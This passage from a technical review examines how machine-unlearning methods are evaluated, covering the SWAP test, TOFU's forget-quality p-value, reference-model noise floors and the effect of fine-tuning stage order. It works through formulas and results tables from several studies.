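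Advantage with F as the forget set: a(F) − a(T)

Advantage with T as the forget set: a(T) − a(F)

A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so the attacker's bias towards certain examples is the same in both splits and cancels out, which makes the average zero. The proof doesn't depend on the batch size or the number of steps, so retraining with any recipe scores zero, provided the developer uses the same one for both splits.

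An evaluator therefore knows the target without retraining any models or measuring their noise floor. A finite number of runs still adds noise, which can only lower the quality score because the score takes an absolute value. Tu and colleagues averaged three models per split, and their retrained CIFAR-10 models scored 0.993 instead of 1.

In the same experiment, SSD scored 0.888, and the original model with no unlearning scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute the original model's score partly to weak attacks. Two methods that change only the network's final layer scored about 0.575, slightly worse than the original model.

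They also prove that the advantage against an (ε, δ)-unlearning method is at most

2 · [1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)]

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.10. It reaches 1 at ε ≈ 1.1, and larger values of ε give no useful limit because the advantage can never exceed 1. Tu and colleagues' main experiments used models with privacy guarantees of ε = 50 or more, so the falling scores they saw at larger ε do not test the bound. A smaller experiment, with linear models and ε between 0.3 and 0.8, does test it. The advantage in that experiment was at most 0.010, far below the bound.

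### What the SWAP test requires

The developer has to train original models for both splits and run the unlearning method on each. This is easy in a benchmark but harder for a real deletion request, because the developer needs a second original model trained on the test set instead of the forget set. The two sets also need to be comparable. If the request covers all the records from one hospital, a random test set is a poor match for them. Retraining would still score zero, but the score for an unlearning method would average its results on two different tasks, one of which may be much easier.

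A swapped pair of splits works better than two arbitrary splits. If some examples are in the forget set both times and others are in the test set both times, an attacker could memorise those lists and ignore the model. Tu and colleagues show that such an attacker can have an advantage of 1 even against retraining. In a swapped pair, every forget example becomes a test example and vice versa, so memorising the lists gives no advantage.

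The SWAP test detects differences between deleted and unseen examples, but not every difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one. Like U-LiRA, it cannot distinguish a destroyed model from a perfectly unlearned one, so the evaluator has to measure accuracy separately.

### Why subtracting the retrained score is different

A simpler approach would be to run the attack on a single split and subtract its accuracy on a retrained model from its accuracy on the unlearned one. Tu and colleagues use six examples, A to F, to show the problem with this. An attacker estimates the probability that each example was in the forget set and guesses "forgotten" if the estimate is 0.5 or higher. For a retrained model, the estimates are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. One unlearning method leaves a trace that raises the estimate for each deleted example by 0.1, and a worse method leaves one that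 raises it by 0.2.

If D, E and F are the forget set, neither increase moves an estimate across 0.5. The attacker is right on four of the six examples for all three models, so both methods score zero after subtraction. If A, B and C are the forget set, the first method changes the attacker's guess for B, and the second changes the guesses for B and C. The SWAP test includes both cases and gives the methods advantages of 1/6 and 1/3, so it ranks them correctly.

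The problem in this example comes from using a single split, not from the subtraction. Subtracting the retrained advantage in both splits and averaging would give exactly the SWAP result, because the two retrained terms cancel, so swapping makes those retrained models unnecessary.

### An audit that covers every recipe

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a similar comparison to calculate a lower bound on ε. In each run, the auditor trains a model on the retain set plus a random half of a pool of candidate batches, then unlearns that half. The auditor then guesses which candidate batches the model trained on and can abstain when unsure. If more than half of the guesses are right across many runs, the unlearned models still contain information about the batches they were supposed to forget.

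Their definition accepts any reference algorithm that sees only the retain set. Let U₁ and U₂ be the unlearned models for two different selections of batches, and let V be the reference model. If the method satisfies the definition with δ = 0, then

Pr[U₁ ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V ∈ R] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[U₂ ∈ R]

The outer terms don't involve the reference, so the auditor can test this limit without knowing the recipe or retraining any models. If the guesses are too accurate for the limit to hold, the auditor can rule out every possible reference at that ε.

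This argument can show that a method matches no valid recipe but not that it matches one, so it solves only part of the composite problem. It also works poorly when δ is above zero, because combining the two inequalities increases δ to (1 + e^ε)δ, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues say can be too large for a useful bound.

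## Applying this to language models

Pretraining a large language model again for every reference model is rarely possible, so most studies of unlearning in language models start from a pretrained checkpoint. The original model is that checkpoint fine-tuned on all the data, and a retrained model is the same checkpoint fine-tuned only on the retain set.

The retrained models all start from the same pretrained checkpoint and differ only in the randomness of fine-tuning. Many developers freeze the checkpoint and train small added matrices called adapters, whose random starting values are part of that randomness. The retrained models don't reflect variation between pretraining runs, such as occasional loss spikes. This is appropriate for a request to delete only fine-tuning data, but the results don't apply to requests to delete pretraining data. If the deleted text had been used in pretraining,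 it would still influence every retrained model.

Fine-tuning is also fast enough to make training several reference models practical. Lanyon and colleagues report that a model with about one billion parameters took roughly ten minutes to train on a common unlearning benchmark. At that rate, retraining ten models would take under two hours, and retraining 512, the number in the NeurIPS competition, would take about three and a half days.

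### TOFU's forget quality

That benchmark comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for which GPT-4 generated 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are fictitious, no checkpoint can have been trained on text about them before fine-tuning. The evaluator fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then unlearns 2, 10 or 20 of them, giving 40, 200 or 400 forget questions.

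For each question q, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio:

R = [average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over five wrong answers â] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A low ratio means the model favours the correct answer.

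The evaluator then compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget questions with those of one retrained model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and there are n questions, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2·exp(−n·D²)

This p-value is the benchmark's "forget quality", and Maini and colleagues read a high value as strong forgetting. It depends heavily on n:

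| Largest gap D | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 10 points | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 15 points | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

A 15-point gap looks like excellent forgetting when the forget set contains two authors and like complete failure when it contains 20, so forget quality cannot be compared across forget sets of different sizes.

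The score also depends on the seed of the retrained model, because the test treats that model's ratios as fixed. Maini and colleagues chose a ratio over a raw probability partly because the same answer can have different probabilities under two retraining seeds. They compared the three models they had retrained for the three sizes of forget set, but they did not compare two seeds. On questions that neither model in a pair had seen, the p-values were 0.77, 0.87 and 0.99, which they took as confirmation that the test recognises similar models.

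Those p-values are less reassuring when converted back into gaps. The 0.77 and 0.99, from 40 questions, correspond to gaps of 15 and 10 points, and the 0.87, from 200 questions, corresponds to 6 points. By the triangle inequality, swapping one reference for another that is 15 points away can change an unlearned model's gap by up to 15 points. With 40 questions, increasing the gap from 20 to 35 points lowers forget quality from 0.40 to 0.014.

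Large failures are still visible. When Maini and colleagues unlearned two authors from Llama-2-7B, all four of their baseline methods scored 0.01 or lower, and a score that low requires a gap of at least 37.5 points. But a method that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.6, since two retrained models can score 0.77 against each other. A ruined model can also score high. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, so they report forget quality alongside a measure of general usefulness.

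Lanyon and colleagues used forget quality to test whether training seeds matter for language models too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with five training seeds, then ran each unlearning method once on each model to remove two authors. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the scores covered nearly the whole possible range. With only one run per model, they could not separate the effect of the training seed from that of the unlearning seed. The score is also a p-value based on 40 questions, which exaggerates the spread, since it falls from 0.99 to 0.014 when the gap grows from 10 to 35 points.

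### What later work does about the single reference

Maini and colleagues judged the competition's approach of training hundreds of models infeasible for language models. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still defines forget quality as a p-value against one retrained model. *KUDA* (2026) avoids the retrained model by treating a truth ratio near 1 as the target for forgetting. This removes the dependence on the retrained model's seed, but it assumes that a model with no training data about an author assigns equal probability to true and false answers about that author. The author's name or birthplace could easily make one answer more likely.

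Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework that keeps forget quality among its privacy metrics. They also tested the metrics on 60 models, half of which had trained on facts about 20 authors. A good metric should separate the two halves, but one based on word overlap with the correct answer scored a random model trained on the facts higher than a random model without them only 79% of the time. The models without the facts had trained on various altered and alternative datasets, so they are not draws from a single retraining distribution and cannot provide a noise floor for one.

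In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from a retrained one, then computed the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. Their score is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. To measure the noise floor, they calculated the same score between models retrained with three different seeds. No unlearning method came close to that baseline.

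One of their examples shows how much retrained models can differ. The question asks for the profession of an invented author's father, which none of the retrained models had seen. The figures are negative log-probabilities, so lower means likelier:

| Answer | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | Closest unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
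| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| A dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 16.1 |

Model A assigns "videographer" about 180 times the probability that model C does. Some of that gap arises because Cho and colleagues listed the answers to which A assigned the highest probability. Their description of the three models as converging on similar answers somewhat overstates the similarity, but the unlearned models are much farther from the retrained models than the retrained models are from each other.

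### An audit that measures ordinary change

A model's loss on the forget set can also change for reasons unrelated to deletion. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, measured two of them. They fine-tuned adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 records from either ArxivMIA, a set of scientific abstracts, or BookMIA, a set of book excerpts. The forget set was 200 of those records. For each of three seeds, they drew new records and trained an original and a retrained model.

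They express any change in loss as a fraction of the change that retraining causes on the forget set:

shift = [loss after − loss of original model] / [loss of retrained model − loss of original model]

A shift of 0 on the forget set means no movement, and 1 means the same movement as retraining. In one control, the model is fine-tuned again on the same data with new randomness. Another control is a routine update on 200 new records without any deletion.

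| Model | Shift on ArxivMIA | Shift on BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new randomness | 0.001 ± 0.014 | −0.008 ± 0.018 |
| Original model after routine update | 0.132 ± 0.009 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained model after routine update | 0.911 ± 0.007 | 0.947 ± 0.006 |

Changing the random seed moved the average loss only one or two percent as much as retraining did, so a single reference may be enough for this metric. But the average covers 200 records and could hide larger changes in individual ones. The retrained models show no spread because each one is compared with itself. Retraining a second model per seed would have measured the reference's variation directly.

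The routine update had a larger effect, narrowing the difference between the original and retrained models on ArxivMIA from 1 to about 0.78. If a developer updates a model after unlearning, the evaluator should apply the same update to the references before comparing the models.

Gulati and Wunder also checked their membership test on retrained models before using it to judge any method. The test is meant to distinguish forget records from records outside the fine-tuning data, using each record's loss relative to the checkpoint's loss. Its score, the AUC, is 0.5 when the two groups are indistinguishable. They required the retrained models' average AUC to fall between 0.45 and 0.55. The test met this requirement on ArxivMIA, where the average was about 0.47 for both language models, but not on BookMIA, where it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen.

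The retrained models had never trained on the forget records, so the problem was in the comparison. BookMIA labels books by whether they were probably in a model's pretraining data. The fine-tuning records came from the "probably yes" group and the comparison records from the "probably no" group, so the test partly measured differences between the two groups of books. When Gulati and Wunder compared the forget set with unused records from the same group, Qwen's retrained models scored 0.523. They made this change after seeing the failure, and only for Qwen.

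To pass the full audit, an unlearned model had to meet all of these conditions:

- an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55
- a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set and at most 0.2 in either direction on the retain set
- a rise of no more than 10% in perplexity on the retain set and on held-out text
- a run without numerical failures

A method's setting passed only if the models from all three seeds passed. On ArxivMIA with Llama, retraining passed, but none of the tested settings of three approximate methods did. The membership test alone would have been too lenient, because four of seven settings of one gradient-ascent method had an average AUC inside the band despite raising perplexity on the retain set at least 12-fold. Averages over seeds were also misleading, since one setting met the shift and perplexity thresholds on average when only one of its three models met both.

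Gulati and Wunder describe the thresholds as engineering tolerances, not statistical ones. With 200 forget and 300 comparison records, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.026, so a model with a true AUC of 0.5 would land outside the band about 6% of the time. With three such models, at least one would land outside it about 16% of the time, and the verdict would then be "inconclusive". The retrained models trained for 150 steps and the original models for 186, so shorter training may explain some of the difference between them. The results cover only two small models with adapters, in the settings tested.

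### Pass marks that retrained models fail

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* checked its own pass marks in a similar way, and most of its retrained models failed them. The study covers nine models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and five seeds each. In each of these 45 cases, the original model learns four made-up facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept. The retrained model gets the same training without the four facts to be forgotten.

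Initially, an unlearned model had to meet three criteria to pass. It had to show no sign, in a rank test, of knowing the forget facts better than similar facts it had never seen. Its loss on the retained facts could be at most 0.5 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. After it relearned the forget facts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the original model on other text had to be within 0.5 nats. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models passed.

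The retrained models passed the rank test in 43 of 45 cases, but met the limit on retained facts in 11, the relearning limit in 7, and all three conditions in one. The original models, which had trained on the retained facts, met the limit for those facts in four cases. Their median loss on them was 1.20 nats, so the limit was stricter than what training had usually achieved. Relearning also changes any model's loss somewhat. When the original models trained again on facts they already knew, the loss of 31 of the 45 changed by more than 0.5 nats.

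To set more realistic limits, the study rebuilt the reference three times for one case in each family. Each family's tolerance was the 90th percentile of the gaps between the rebuilt models on individual facts. The tolerances ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats (factors of about 2.3 to 19 in probability), with a median of 0.93 nats. A single tolerance for all families would therefore have been too strict for some or too loose for others.

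The study then compared each unlearned model with what retraining or the original model achieved, allowing for the family's tolerance. This time 38 of the 820 passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of those 38, 29 came from the Qwen family, whose tolerance was 2.92 nats. When the study used a tolerance of 0.82 nats for every family, only four models passed. A margin based on noise again makes the test easier for developers whose training is less stable.

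The tolerances are also rough estimates, because three references form only three pairs. If the gaps cover just the four forget facts, each tolerance is based on 12 numbers. According to the study, more rebuilt references would make the counts more precise.

The clearest practical lesson is that unlearned models need to be tested on new phrasings. Some were close to the reference on the phrasings used in training or unlearning, but on new paraphrases of the forget facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, so they had retained the facts. Tests that only query the model can also miss retained knowledge. In 12 of 45 cases, all of them passed a crude filter that lowers the scores of the forget answers but leaves the knowledge intact.

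The rank test does not work on TOFU. A retrained model has a loss of about 8 nats on new questions but about 0.5 to 2 on the forget answers, because their style is easy to infer from the remaining authors. The test therefore rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three seeds. On such data, an evaluator needs a retrained model to know what loss to expect.

### When the order of training matters

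Developers often fine-tune language models in stages, for example on instructions, then on mathematics, then on refusing dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how the order of these stages affects unlearning methods that use only gradients on the forget set, such as gradient ascent.

Their theorem concerns a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on datasets A and B in turn. Each stage is a ridge regression that keeps the new weights θ close to the previous ones by minimising

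‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_previous‖²

With data from continuous distributions, the orders A–B and B–A almost surely give different weights. Both models then unlearn the same k examples, X_U with labels y_U, by gradient ascent with step size η:

θ ← θ + (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_U θ − y_U)

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels. If Δ₀ is the difference in weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

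Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U

M stretches the difference in every direction that the forget examples span. If it stretches one direction by 10% per step, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues show that the mean squared difference between the two models' test predictions eventually grows exponentially. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, that difference could be at most 4ε, so after enough steps at least one of them must be more than ε away from it.

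The algebra doesn't depend on what caused the initial difference, so in this linear setting gradient ascent would also amplify differences between training seeds. That may be part of why Lanyon and colleagues found more variation among unlearned models than among retrained ones. But the theorem assumes that both orders have the same target. If the order of stages is part of the training recipe, A–B and B–A can have different retrained models, so missing a shared target is less of a failure.

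Yu and colleagues' experiment with language models avoids this problem. They fine-tuned five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages, on instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and safety refusals. They kept the first three stages in a fixed order and placed the safety stage in each of the four possible positions. Removing the safety stage always leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four original models share one retraining distribution.

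They then unlearned the refusals for one epoch. The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings:

| Position of safety stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Forgetting was weakest when the safety stage came last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Side effects also varied with position. With gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on a mathematics test differed between positions by up to 24 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama and up to 28 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. These differences mean that the same method with the same settings cannot match the shared retrained model from all four positions. Yu and colleagues did not train that model, so the results do not show which position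 brings unlearning closest to it.

To check whether random seeds explained the pattern, they repeated the experiment with four seeds on Qwen 1.5B. The 95% confidence intervals for each position were narrow over the first few unlearning steps, then steadily widened. The main results use one run per position because fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model through all four stages took about a day on four H100 GPUs. The large gaps in the table are therefore more credible than the small ones, such as the one between 0.33 and 0.48 for two positions with the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

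Using more seeds would not remove the effect of the safety stage's position in the training order. Averaging over many seeds with the safety stage last gives a precise estimate for models trained in that order, but any gap between that average and the retraining average remains. Averaging over positions removes the distinction, but few developers need that average. For Llama 8B, the four positions average 8.3, while the model with the safety stage last scored 2.9. Random shuffling within a stage is different, because an average over shuffles describes the procedure the developer actually uses.

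The training recipe should therefore specify the order of stages, and every original and retrained model should follow that order. If a developer offers a method for models whose training history is unknown, the evaluator should test several orders and report the results for each separately. The theorem does not cover methods that also train on the retain set. These methods may depend less on order, but an evaluator would have to test that.
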